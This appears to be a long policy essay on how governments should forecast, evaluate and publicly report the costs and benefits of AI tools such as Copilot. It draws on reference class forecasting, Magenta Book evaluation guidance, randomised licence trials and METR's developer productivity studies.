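The real record is probably worse than the dataset shows. The dataset leaves out terminated projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to share data. Its costs also exclude running and maintenance, which may be most of the bill for an AI service that charges by usage.

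About half of this dataset comes from reports that federal agencies had to send OMB on the estimated and actual costs of their IT projects. The researchers obtained these records through freedom of information requests. Agencies don't have to report either figure for OMB's AI inventory, so nobody will be able to build a similar dataset from it.

### Forecasting the benefits

There is much less evidence on benefits than on costs. The National Audit Office reviewed its own past reports and found that public projects persistently overestimate benefits and underestimate cost and time. Mott MacDonald's brief included benefit shortfalls, but the consultants found too little data to recommend an uplift for them. Park notes that the Treasury requires planners to adjust costs, time and benefits, while the Department for Transport applies the method to costs only.

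Where there is no data, the Treasury suggests calculating a switching value, which is how far benefits could fall before the project stopped being worthwhile. If the 100-person office from the first section had forecast £165,000 of realised benefit and £98,000 of costs:

(£165,000 − £98,000) ÷ £165,000 = 41%

The tool loses money if the benefit falls more than 41% short of the forecast. A shortfall that large is plausible, because HMRC's randomly allocated Copilot licences saved less than half as much time as users reported in the government's first trial.

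Where some data exist, a planner can combine the outside view with the plan. In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo describe a five-step version of the method. The planner makes an ordinary estimate and then moves it towards the average of the reference class. The less reliable such estimates have been in the past, the further it moves:

Corrected estimate = class average + reliability × (own estimate − class average)

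Reliability runs from 0, when past estimates were no better than guesses, to 1, when they predicted results perfectly. Suppose the office expects its drafting tool to save 20 minutes a day, similar tools had measured savings of 12 minutes, and the reliability of past estimates was 0.25. The corrected saving is 12 + 0.25 × (20 − 12) = 14 minutes. This lowers the office's forecast from £220,000 a year to £154,000 before it buys any licences.

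Railway projects suggest that AI benefits are likely to fall short when fewer people use a system than forecast. A railway can open on budget and still fail because half the expected passengers never come. Take-up should therefore have its own reference class, separate from the one for minutes saved per user.

### Whether the method improved forecasts

Park compared 39 large British transport projects approved after the Treasury made the method compulsory in 2003 with the 50 that Mott MacDonald had reviewed. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%.

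That comparison makes the method look better than it is. The earlier projects included defence, health and IT, whereas 35 of the 39 later ones were roads. Overruns also seem to be measured from different starting points. According to Treasury guidance, its higher uplifts, which come from the 2002 review, are based on overruns measured from the outline business case. Park measured them from final approval, after engineers had finished the design, and acknowledges that much of the cost growth happens before then. Cancelled projects are also missing.

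A second comparison with 68 American transport projects from the same period is better. American planners, who didn't use the method, set budgets that 70% of projects should have met, and 53% did. British planners, who did use it, set budgets that 50% should have met, and 62% did. The two countries differ in other ways, but a general improvement in construction can't explain why only the British beat their target. Most British projects finished under budget, but the average was still an overrun because a few went badly wrong, the worst costing 176% more than planned.

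Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared reference class forecasting with the usual alternatives, such as computer simulation of a project's risks. On real project data, it was the most accurate method for both cost and time. Tests of this kind use finished projects, so they show that the method predicts well but not that officials under pressure would use it properly.

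A more accurate budget doesn't reduce a project's cost and could increase it. Park cites the objection that managers tend to spend any contingency fund they have, and that planners may become more optimistic if they know someone will add an uplift later. To deal with the first problem, the Green Book tells departments not to hand the contingency to the project. Instead, each department estimates the total it might need across all its projects and plans its reserves accordingly.

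### Choosing a class for AI projects

The £45 billion forecast for digital government took the inside view, since analysts worked out what automation could replace and not what earlier automation had saved. For a government that wants the outside view, there are at least three possible reference classes:

| Class | Size | What it can help forecast | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public IT projects | 2,759 with cost data | The cost of building a system | Ends in 2014, without abandoned projects or running costs |
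| Cancelled public algorithms | 61 | Why systems get cancelled | No count of the systems still in use |
| US federal AI uses that agencies retired | 314 | How long a use lasts | No reasons and no costs |

Public IT projects are the best reference class for the cost of a custom-built system. For a £10 million plan, their median gives a forecast of £10 million, their mean gives £21 million, and the Treasury's generic uplift for software gives £30 million. The gap between these figures is a good reason to publish the reference class and the statistic with the forecast. Public IT projects suit an off-the-shelf chat assistant much less well, because there is little to build and the uncertainty is about usage.

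The second class comes from *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a Data Justice Lab study of automated decision systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Not all of them used machine learning. The study found 61 cases, including 18 bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that it classed as pre-emptive. The other 43 were real projects, of which three ended in development, nine after a pilot and 31 after going into use.

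The 43 cases don't show that 72% of all failures happen after launch, because the researchers found these cases by asking experts and searching the press and official documents. Those methods are unlikely to catch a system that an office quietly switched off after a pilot. The cases also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many systems were running. The rate would be more than 20% if there were 200 systems and less than 1% if there were 5,000.

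The study is useful for listing the risks. Governments' own doubts about whether the system worked played a part in 31 of the 61 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19, though nine of those 19 were city ordinances, not court cases. A forecast for a new fraud-detection system should therefore include the cost of a legal challenge. The detailed case studies also show that problems can take years to appear. Michigan's unemployment system ran for about two years, Durham police's tool for assessing offenders for about four, and the Los Angeles police's use of PredPol, which predicts where crimes will happen, for about eleven. A report on the first year would have missed most of what went wrong.

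American agencies retired about 15–18% of the previous year's AI uses in the 2025 inventory. Despite the gaps in that record, the figure can correct the common assumption that a system will last ten years, the Green Book's standard appraisal period for proposals other than infrastructure. If 15–18% of uses ended every year, only one in five to one in seven would last that long. A business case that spreads the setup cost over ten years of savings would then include savings from years that most systems never reach.

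None of the three reference classes covers the benefits of AI. The best candidates are the few trials with independently measured savings or randomly allocated licences. Departments could build a proper reference class by recording the forecast and the result for every finished or abandoned AI project, as the Green Book's rule on forecast errors already implies they should.

### Claims that most AI projects fail

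None of the failure rates often quoted for AI projects in news stories and by consultants (80%, 85% or 95%) provides a ready-made reference class.

The 85% comes from a 2018 press release in which the research firm Gartner predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would deliver "erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. This was a forecast, and a project can produce some erroneous outcomes without failing. The 80% became popular through a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which attributed it to "some estimates". RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail, but did not measure how many do.

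The 95% figure comes from a 2025 report by a group at MIT, based on interviews, a survey and a review of public announcements. In that report, 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded. For general-purpose chatbots, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had put one into use, which is four in five of those that ran a pilot.

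Even an accurate failure rate is a poor guide to whether the spending was worthwhile. Suppose a department runs ten pilots at £50,000 each, drops nine, and keeps one that saves £1 million a year after its running costs. Its failure rate is 90%, but it is £500,000 better off after a year. Similarly, Redden and colleagues don't always regard cancellation as a bad outcome. They praise the German state of Baden-Württemberg for commissioning an outside evaluation of its trial of a burglary-prediction system and using the results in deciding to stop. A failure rate that counts this case the same as Robodebt is not useful for forecasting.

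### The critics

In 2018, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the research on cost overruns in a paper whose title called the findings "fake news". One dispute is over which figure to measure an overrun from. Flyvbjerg uses the estimate at the time of the decision to build, while critics prefer the contract price. If a project is estimated at £10 million in the business case, contracted at £13 million and finished for £14.3 million, the overrun is 43% measured from the business case and 10% measured from the contract.

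Both figures are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. A minister who approved the project because it would cost £10 million needs to know about the 43%, while a contract manager needs the 10%. Planners get a wrong forecast only if they mix the two, for example by adding an uplift based on contract overruns to an early business case.

Critics also dispute the cause of overruns. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, argue that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on "methodological artifacts" and that its supporters try to explain almost everything with it. Other researchers point to changes in scope, difficult ground and poor management. The cause matters less for forecasting than for judging value, because a reference class includes overruns from every cause. If a department expands an AI pilot from 500 staff to 5,000,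 its bill will rise steeply even though nobody made a mistake. Recording the cost per user as well as the total would distinguish this kind of growth from an overrun.

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, which insists on consistent starting points, complete data and the recognition that overruns have fat tails. In a second reply, *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019) say they had identified 14 statistical errors and that the critics addressed only one, by silently deleting a recommendation to measure uncertainty with the standard deviation. They are right about the standard deviation, at least for IT, because the tail in the IT data is so fat that the measure jumps whenever a new disaster enters the sample. But the critics' silence on the other 13 points doesn't mean they accept them,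 and the hostile tone on both sides makes the exchange a poor guide to who is right about causes.

Their best argument is that a rival study by Ika of 161 projects relied on supervisors' recollections of how well each project had gone. The supervisors used a seven-point scale where 1 to 3 meant failure and 4 to 7 meant success, so random answers would have classed about 57% of the projects as successes. The survey of Copilot users had a similar fault, because it gave them no way to report losing time.

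### Whether AI changes too fast for the past to apply

Using a reference class means assuming that the future will resemble the past, but AI models have changed more in four years than road-building has in forty. A department could reasonably object that a project from 2014, or even 2024, is no guide to a system it will buy in 2027.

The objection is strong for the part of the forecast that covers what a model can do. An average of old trials would make new tools look worse than they are, so a planner should base that part on recent tests of the specific tool.

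The argument that AI projects differ from earlier IT projects is much weaker for everything around the model. Staff still have to learn the tool and decide whether to use it, lawyers have to approve it, and someone has to connect it to old databases. These same tasks made earlier IT projects late and expensive. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the size of IT overruns between 2002 and 2014, even though smartphones and cloud computing arrived in that period.

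Rapid change can also add costs. A federal agency that planned for ChatGPT at the $1 promotional price would have far exceeded its budget when the promotion ended, even if the technology worked. Fast change is therefore a reason to widen the forecast range, not to drop the correction.

Departments can check whether a class has gone out of date. They can use the projects that finished in 2023 and 2024 to forecast the ones that finished in 2025 and 2026, then count how many of the later projects stayed within the eight-in-ten estimate. If about 80% did, the class still works. If only half did, the uplift is too low, and if nearly all did, it is probably too high. The check needs only each project's original forecast and final result, but few departments have kept both.

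## Evaluation standards and how to make a fair comparison

A department that keeps its forecasts and results can see how far apart they are, but it can't tell how much of the result came from the AI tool. That requires comparing the results of staff who used the tool with a good estimate of what the same staff would have achieved without it.

Under the Magenta Book, British departments must evaluate every policy, programme and project in proportion to its importance. The UK government expects a substantial evaluation when a project is high-profile, risky, expensive or likely to teach something useful. For a pilot, departments should consider the cost of the full rollout, so a trial of 300 AI licences counts as expensive if the department might later buy 30,000. Evaluators should start planning and estimate their budget when officials write the first business case.

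The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, recommends that evaluators consider a randomised experiment first and choose another method only if an experiment isn't feasible or appropriate. AI suits experiments because a department can give the software to some caseworkers and not others. Evaluators should also measure the old process before the rollout, check whether the tool works differently for different groups of people, and name the AI model that staff used.

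### How the official guide ranks designs

The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, a supplement to the Magenta Book, ranks designs by how confidently an evaluator can say that a policy caused a change. The middle column applies the ranking to an AI drafting tool.

| Design | For an AI drafting tool | Official rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random allocation | A lottery decides which caseworkers get licences | Strong |
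| Well-matched comparison | Licence holders against similar staff without licences | Strong |
| Unmatched comparison | Volunteers against everyone else | Weaker |
| Predicted against actual | Minutes per letter against a forecast | Weaker |
| No comparison group | Minutes per letter before and after the purchase | Weaker, typically giving the least confidence |

A before-and-after comparison comes last because it cannot separate the policy's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. In the guide's example, if households use less energy after receiving a leaflet on saving energy, the cause could be the leaflet, mild weather, a recession or a media campaign. Departments should not report such a comparison as an impact evaluation unless they can rule out other influences, which is rarely possible.

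The Government Digital Service's Copilot survey falls below even this standard. Nobody timed the work before the trial, so users had to estimate from memory how long it took both with and without Copilot.

### From a question to a design

The AI guidance contains four invented case studies. In one, a department wants to give staff a tool based on a large language model so that they can get through large volumes of documents when they write briefing notes for ministers. The evaluators work through these steps:

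1. They decide that the stated aim, to help process large amounts of information, is too vague to test. After talking to the sponsors and developers, they write down how the tool should work: staff spend less time reading, produce notes faster and perhaps improve ministers' decisions. They also list the risks, such as false statements in the summaries.
2. They settle on two questions. Does the tool help staff produce notes more efficiently, and does it change the quality?
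3. They list the civil servants who write such notes and allocate early access at random. The rest have to wait.
4. Both groups record how many notes they write and how long each one takes.
5. Line managers and an independent expert score a random sample of notes. The expert does not know which notes involved the tool.
6. The evaluators check some of the tool's output for false statements and see whether any reached the finished notes.

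In the invented results, staff with the tool take 3 hours 15 minutes per note and staff without it take 4 hours 55 minutes. Notes written with the tool score 80% for quality, and those written without it score 81%. The department then extends the tool to a larger group and repeats the test.

The design is good, and a department could copy it. Its weak point is that the evaluators don't ask what people did with the time they saved. The tool saves each user more than eight hours, but both groups write about five notes, so the saved time doesn't produce extra notes. The quality scores are reassuring only if the sample was large enough to detect a meaningful drop in quality, and the samples in this phase were fairly small.

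A second case study shows how a poor choice of outcome can spoil a randomised trial. Grant officers use an AI system that flags possible fraud. Officers with the system reject 10% of about 20,000 applications, and officers without it reject 5% of another 20,000. Appeals overturn the same proportion of rejections in both groups, so the evaluators conclude that the extra rejections did not harm legitimate applicants.

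That doesn't follow. If applicants overturn 4% of rejections in each group:

Without the system: 1,000 rejections × 4% = 40 people wrongly rejected

With the system: 2,000 rejections × 4% = 80 people wrongly rejected

The system doubled the number of proven mistakes among the same number of applications. The evaluators should have divided successful appeals by applications instead of rejections. In a note to the example, the UK government suggests a better measure, having separate staff re-check a set of decisions.

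### Drawing lots for licences

Random allocation works because chance spreads keen, experienced and overworked people across both groups, along with differences that nobody recorded. It need not cost much when licences are scarce. At the Department for Work and Pensions, a lottery would have used no more Copilot licences than the first-come, first-served system did.

The trial has to be large enough. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect is:

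People per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The standard deviation measures how much people differ. If the time staff spend on letters has a standard deviation of 60 minutes a day, each group needs 16 × (60/12)² = 400 people to detect a saving of 12 minutes, and 1,600 to detect a saving of 6 minutes.

A trial can understate a tool's benefit if people without a licence gain from colleagues who have one. For example, a caseworker with a licence may summarise a long file and forward the summary to a colleague without one. If the tool saves its users 12 minutes a day and their colleagues 4, the trial will show a saving of only 8. Evaluators can avoid this by randomly assigning licences to whole teams, but people in the same team tend to work alike, so each extra person adds less information. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates, the trial needs 1.9 times as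 many people, or 760 per group instead of 400.

Staff without licences may also use a free chatbot. The trial then measures what the paid tool adds to the free one, which may be what the department needs to know before it pays.

The UK government lists stability over time as one of the conditions for a randomised trial, but vendors constantly update AI tools. The comparison stays fair after an update because both groups are observed over the same months, but the result is harder to use. If the tool saves 5 minutes a day before the update and 25 after it, a trial split evenly between the two versions will show an average saving of 15 minutes, which is wrong for both. Evaluators should record the date of each update and report results for each version separately, which requires a larger trial.

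If everyone already has the tool, a department can randomly choose which staff to encourage to use it, for example by offering them a training session. Suppose 60% of the staff offered training use the tool, compared with 40% of the others, and the staff offered training save an average of 3 minutes a day relative to the others. The 3 minutes came from the extra 20% who took up the tool, so it saved them 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 minutes a day each. This estimate is wrong if the training also makes people faster in some other way, such as by teaching them to write shorter letters.

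### Staggering the rollout

Departments often install software in stages, which lets evaluators compare offices that have it with offices still waiting, at almost no cost. Suppose 12 offices get a tool, three each month, in an order drawn by lot. The evaluator can compare three offices that have the tool with nine that don't in the first month, six with six in the second, and nine with three in the third. From the fourth month every office has the tool, so this method can't measure effects that take a year to appear.

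The comparison also fails if managers choose which offices get the tool first, because they will probably start with the keenest. The official ranking rates comparisons of early and late adopters as weak for this reason. Offices that expect the tool soon may also put off difficult work until it arrives, which makes the tool look better than it is. And if the vendor releases a much better version in the third month, only three offices remain to compare it with.

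In a small office, the same people can alternate between working with and without the tool. The AI guidance describes 12 grant officers who work for 20 days, with six chosen by lot each day to use the tool. That gives 120 officer-days with the tool and 120 without, though the guidance gives 60 for each, apparently by mistake. But switching may confuse officers, and they may carry habits from one day to the next.

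### Matching similar groups

Sometimes nobody thinks of evaluation until the tool is already in use. In another of the government's invented examples, 300 GP practices volunteer to pilot an AI system that warns of worsening lung disease, and evaluators arrive a year after every practice in England has it. They use old records to find similar patients at practices outside the pilot, and compare how the two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. For a drafting tool, the calculation might be:

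Offices with the tool: from 50 minutes a letter to 40, a fall of 10

Similar offices without it: from 52 minutes to 47, a fall of 5

Estimated saving: 10 − 5 = 5 minutes a letter

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, even if they started at different levels. Several years of earlier data showing the groups moving in parallel would support this assumption. It fails if the volunteers were already improving faster, or if the comparison offices buy a different AI tool halfway through. Matching works only on recorded characteristics, and old records rarely show how interested people were in AI.

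### Developers who thought they were faster

The best-known demonstration that people misjudge how much time AI saves them comes from METR, a research organisation that studies AI capabilities. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models.

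For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results come to:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers took 19% longer with AI, and afterwards they still believed that it had made them 20% faster.

The measured times were also self-reported, although the researchers had screen recordings to check them against. Developers recorded how long they had spent on each task, and random allocation provided the comparison with working without AI. They went wrong when they had to estimate how much longer the work would have taken without AI, which is what most government surveys ask people to do.

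*Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) reported that almost three-quarters of the participants in the British trial of AI coding assistants thought the software was good value. Their estimate of 56 minutes saved a day may have been right. METR's developers were experts working on very large projects with strict quality standards, where AI had the least to add, and other studies had found that AI made programmers faster on simpler set tasks. But METR's developers also mistakenly reported a saving, so the officials' confidence is little evidence of whether AI saved them time.

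### METR's second attempt

METR started a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, so the experiment was missing the tasks where AI helps most. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.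 METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50.

The problem had existed in a milder form from the start. A developer who wrote that they had taken part in the first study also held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

Because of the follow-up, METR no longer thinks the slowdown describes current AI, and it is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and randomizing people instead of tasks. Because METR published its data, outsiders can also look for patterns in them. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% for the tasks where developers had expected AI to help most. People may therefore be better at judging which tasks suit AI than at judging how much time it saves.

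Asking people is still tempting because it is much easier. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier study.

Government departments have an advantage over METR because they can decide which staff get a licence, whereas METR depended on volunteers. That advantage will shrink as staff come to rely on AI and resent losing access, so trials are easiest to run before a tool becomes a normal part of the job.

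### Registering the plan and publishing the result

The same data can produce very different savings figures, as they did in the Department for Work and Pensions' Copilot analysis. An analyst who chooses which analysis to report after seeing the results can pick the figure the department would like best.

*Transparency in Government Evaluation Research* (Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink), an annex to the revised Magenta Book, sets out the official procedure. Before evaluators collect data, they write a plan that states the outcomes, the statistical method, the rules for excluding people and the sample size needed. They date and archive it. If they change the plan later, they must explain why and also present the results that follow the original plan most closely, even if those are not the headline figures.

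The plan usually stays inside the department. Blumenau and colleagues recommend publishing it only where that is proportionate, because delivery timetables change and publication takes effort. Evaluators can instead email a copy to the Evaluation Task Force. That is reasonable for a small pilot, but if ministers intend to announce the savings, outsiders need access to the plan so they can check that nobody changed the measure of success.

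The Cabinet Office's *Evaluation Registry guidance* requires central departments to list all planned, live and completed evaluations since 1 April 2024 on a public registry. They must register a planned evaluation within 12 weeks of approving it and before they collect any data. The entry needs little more than a title, the type of evaluation, a short description and an expected publication date, but that is enough for an outsider to notice when a promised report never appears.

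Unpublished failures distort the record even when every published study is honest. If 40 offices test a tool that does nothing, about one will find a statistically significant saving by chance, and another will find a significant loss. If only the first office publishes, readers will see a successful trial and no evidence against it. Small trials can also miss real savings, so a report of no effect should state how large an effect the trial could have detected.

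### Who runs the evaluation

The Magenta Book offers two ways to make an evaluation credible. Independent evaluators can carry it out, or respected outsiders can steer it and review its design and findings. Departments often contract evaluations out, but the evaluator's client is then the department that bought the tool.

Separating the evaluators completely from the delivery team would also be a mistake, since the people installing a tool know how staff use it and when the next update is due. But the AI guidance involves the delivery team too much. In the briefing-note example, the evaluators involve the team closely in "design, data collection, analysis and reporting". The delivery team should help with the design, and perhaps with collecting data, but it should not help to analyse or report the result because it has an interest in it.

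An evaluator's independence is of little use if the buyer controls publication, as PwC's undelivered report on Robodebt showed. With a dated entry in a public register, MPs and journalists would have known to ask about that report, though the entry would not have forced the department to release it.

### Rules in the United States

The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 requires the largest federal agencies to appoint an evaluation officer, publish a yearly evaluation plan and list the questions they need evidence to answer. The plan covers only the evaluations an agency considers significant, and the Act doesn't require an agency to evaluate any particular AI system.

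GAO's 2021 AI accountability framework gives managers and auditors questions to ask about governance, data, performance and monitoring. An auditor might check, for example, whether an agency set performance measures and keeps testing the system after launch. The framework is voluntary, and it focuses more on whether a system works as intended than on whether the office would have done just as well without it. An agency could follow it without ever comparing its AI tool with anything else.

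### How often departments follow the rules

There is no published count of how many British AI projects meet the Magenta Book's standards. In May 2026, the registry held more than 1,400 completed evaluations and more than 400 planned or ongoing ones, but nobody can calculate a rate from those numbers without knowing how many projects needed an evaluation.

The best-known general figure is from 2019, when the Prime Minister's Implementation Unit found that only 8% of the £432 billion committed to major government projects had robust evaluation plans and 64% had no evaluation plans. The government has since set up the Evaluation Task Force, so evaluation has probably improved.

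For AI, the best evidence comes from the trials. The UK government acknowledged in its AI guidance that few impact evaluations of AI had taken place. HM Revenue and Customs came closest to the standard by allocating Copilot licences randomly, but it still relied on users' own estimates. The Department for Work and Pensions took no measurements before its trial, which Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* (2026) lists among the evaluation's limitations.

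Australia did no better. Its government distributed more than 5,765 Copilot licences between January and June 2024 and acknowledges that agencies nominated the staff who received them.

### Whether trials are worth the trouble

According to the official guide, a randomised trial takes longer to set up than other designs, needs more management and can cost more. METR's first study covered about 490 hours of work, which at $150 an hour comes to roughly $74,000, not counting the researchers' time. An office with 100 licences at £300 a year would spend more on a trial of that size than on a year's licences.

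A trial costs less relative to the licences as the purchase grows. At the same price, the 32,000 licences that HM Revenue and Customs bought would cost £9.6 million a year, and a £200,000 trial would add about 2% to the first year's bill. Under the Magenta Book, a cheap, low-risk tool that other offices have already tested needs only light monitoring.

Speed is a better objection to randomised trials than cost, because the vendor may have replaced the product by the time the results are published. But simpler designs can be slow too. DWP (2026) did not run a randomised trial, and it took about ten months after its last survey to publish its Copilot evaluation, on 29 January. Much of that time presumably went on analysis and approval, which every design needs.

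The government's answer is the approach described in *Test and Learn* (Voisey, Crabolu et al., 2026), another annex to the Magenta Book. A team starts by testing, on a small scale, the assumptions that matter most and have the least evidence behind them, then changes the service and tests again. *Testing, Learning and Adapting* (Crabolu, 2026) quotes the politician Pat McFadden's summary of the appeal: "How do we make this better by next Friday?"

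For the invented drafting tool, the riskiest assumption might be that senior staff can check AI drafts as quickly as ordinary letters. The office could test this by timing checks of 100 of each over two weeks. Voisey and colleagues want teams to agree in advance which results would lead to which decisions, and to document every change. The office might decide, for example, to rewrite the tool's instructions if AI drafts take more than two minutes longer to check.

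Test and Learn's designers present it as preparation for a trial, and it does not replace one. In their main example, the prison and probation service tried a programme to reduce reoffending at three prisons and in two probation regions, improved it, and then began a randomised trial. The programme did not involve AI, but the same sequence would suit a new AI tool. GO Lab, an Oxford research group that is evaluating the government's Test, Learn and Grow programme, calls the Test and Learn annex an odd addition to the Magenta Book because it does not describe an evaluation method. The danger is that a department will run the quick tests, skip the trial and publish the best early result as a saving.

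A trial is supposed to begin once the tool is stable, but an AI tool that changes every month never reaches that point. A department could instead keep a small, randomly chosen group of staff on the old process after the rollout and compare their work with everyone else's each quarter. If it drew a new group every quarter, nobody would go without the tool for long, and each major update would get its own comparison.

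## A public report that counts failure, rework and risk

A fair trial gives a department a sound estimate of the minutes an AI system saves, but the department can still publish only that figure. To show whether the system was worth having, it could publish one page a year with eight lines: the baseline and the evidence for it, the realised benefit, the full cost, rework, failure cost, risk cost, harms nobody can price, and the forecast officials made when they approved the system.

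### The arithmetic for one office

A hypothetical benefits office gives an AI assistant to 1,000 caseworkers, who each work 220 days a year and cost £25 an hour. In a survey, they report saving 20 minutes a day each. The office makes 40,000 decisions a year.

| Step | Minutes per person per day | Value per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users' own estimate | 20 | £1,833,000 |
| Measured against a comparison group | 14 | £1,283,000 |
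| After colleagues' rework | 10 | £917,000 |
| Half becomes output or lower spending | 5 | £458,000 |
| Licences and support | | −£300,000 |
| 400 extra wrong decisions at £300 each | | −£120,000 |
| 0.5% yearly chance of a £20 million failure | | −£100,000 |
| Net benefit | | −£62,000 |

The 14 minutes already account for the time caseworkers spend checking their own drafts. Supervisors and other colleagues do the four minutes of rework, so no time is counted twice.

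The tool loses about £0.06 million a year, even though the office could truthfully announce that staff reported savings worth £1.83 million. The result depends mostly on what people do with the freed time. If all of it became output or lower spending, the net benefit would be about £0.40 million, and the office breaks even if 57% of it does. A manager who sees the £62,000 loss should find out how staff used the other five minutes a day before cancelling the tool.

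The table is generous about rework. Because it subtracts rework before halving what remains, it assumes that half the supervisors' checking time would have gone to waste anyway. If supervisors are fully stretched, every hour of checking displaces other work and should count in full:

Half of 14 minutes (£642,000) − all 4 minutes of rework (£367,000) = £275,000

The net benefit would then be −£245,000. Either rule is defensible, but the office should state which one it uses and keep to it from year to year.

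### Filling in the eight lines

| Line | What the office measures | Records | Who does it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline and evidence | Time and error rate without the tool | Case-system timestamps, re-checked decisions | Evaluators outside the project team |
| Realised benefit | Extra decisions, or lower pay and overtime | Case counts, payroll | Finance team |
| Full cost | Licences, set-up, training, support, evaluation | Invoices, timesheets | Finance team |
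| Rework | Colleagues' time checking and correcting | Logs from sampled weeks, edit histories | Evaluators |
| Failure cost | Extra wrong decisions and their average cost | Random re-checks, appeals, register of failures | Reviewers who don't know which decisions involved AI |
| Risk cost | Probability and size of rare failures | Registers from similar systems | Risk staff outside the project |
| Unpriced harms | Counts and short descriptions | Complaints, case notes | Complaints team and an advice charity |
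| Forecast at approval | The original figure for every other line | Business case | Finance ministry, which keeps a dated copy |

An office can game any of these lines. For example, it can inflate the baseline by timing the old process during a backlog, so evaluators should publish the dates the baseline covers.

Counting decisions by type keeps caseworkers from raising the realised benefit by closing easy cases first. Comparing payroll with the staffing plan from before the purchase keeps managers from claiming savings from posts that were going to disappear anyway. This line should also include quality. Parker notes that the Office for National Statistics estimates public sector productivity from, for example, both the number of knee operations and how patients fare after them. A benefits office could do the same with the number and accuracy of its decisions.

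Full cost is easy to understate, because a project can charge its set-up work to the IT department or report only the price of a promotional year. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the rulebook for British public bodies, tells buyers to use whole-life cost, which covers maintenance, management, operation and disposal as well as the purchase. Unused licences also need a figure. When a department correctly orders services that it turns out not to need, the Treasury calls this a "constructive loss", and the department has to disclose it in its accounts only if it is significant. The page could print how many licences the office pays for and how many people used one last month.

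Managers can lower the rework figure by telling staff not to log rework or not to check the model's output. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo 2026), an independent paper on measuring time savings, illustrates the second problem with two analysts who use the same model to write a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One finds and fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, leaves the errors in and finishes in six. The second analyst looks better on time alone, but somebody else will have to spend time on the two errors later. The report should therefore show rework and failure cost side by side, so that readers notice if one falls while the other rises.

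An office that counts only appeals can lower its reported failure cost by making appeals harder. It can also blame each error on the caseworker who signed the decision. Re-checking a random sample avoids both problems, as long as the office counts every extra wrong decision under the new process, whoever made it. Reviewers can also be wrong. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026), which tested AI on financial documents, found a mistake in its own answer key. Two models had lost marks for correct answers, and a third had looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. A second reviewer should check any decision where the first disagrees with the office.

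The page should use terms fixed in advance to describe harms that can't be given a monetary value. Otherwise, that line of the report will fill up with bland sentences about learning lessons. The hypothetical office might report that wrong decisions left 31 people without money for more than four weeks, and that two of them had already told staff they were in crisis. An advice charity that sees such cases could write the description, and the office could print a reply.

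A project team can hide a bad forecast by issuing a new one halfway through, so the page should show the original beside any later version. The invented office had forecast £1.83 million of savings minus £0.30 million of costs, so its line would read, "Forecast +£1.53 million a year, result −£0.06 million." The next project's planners also need these pairs of figures to set an uplift.

### What checking costs

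Rework needs to be measured regularly because the time people spend checking AI output varies so much. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, describes the Ada Lovelace Institute's research on AI transcription with social workers and officials in 17 local authorities. Some social workers spent a few minutes checking a transcript or summary, and others spent hours. An average would hide that spread, so the page should give a range. The errors they caught ranged from gibberish in place of names to false reports of suicidal thoughts. Parker argues that any cost-benefit analysis has to count checking time, and that managers shouldn't absorb it as an efficiency.

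In Wilkins (2026), *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, explains why checking time varies. People usually know when something they are writing is finished, she says, but a checker doesn't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like. The headline's broader claim that errors are erasing AI's productivity gains is too sweeping, because several of the randomised studies that Lijo reviews found that people worked faster and better with AI.

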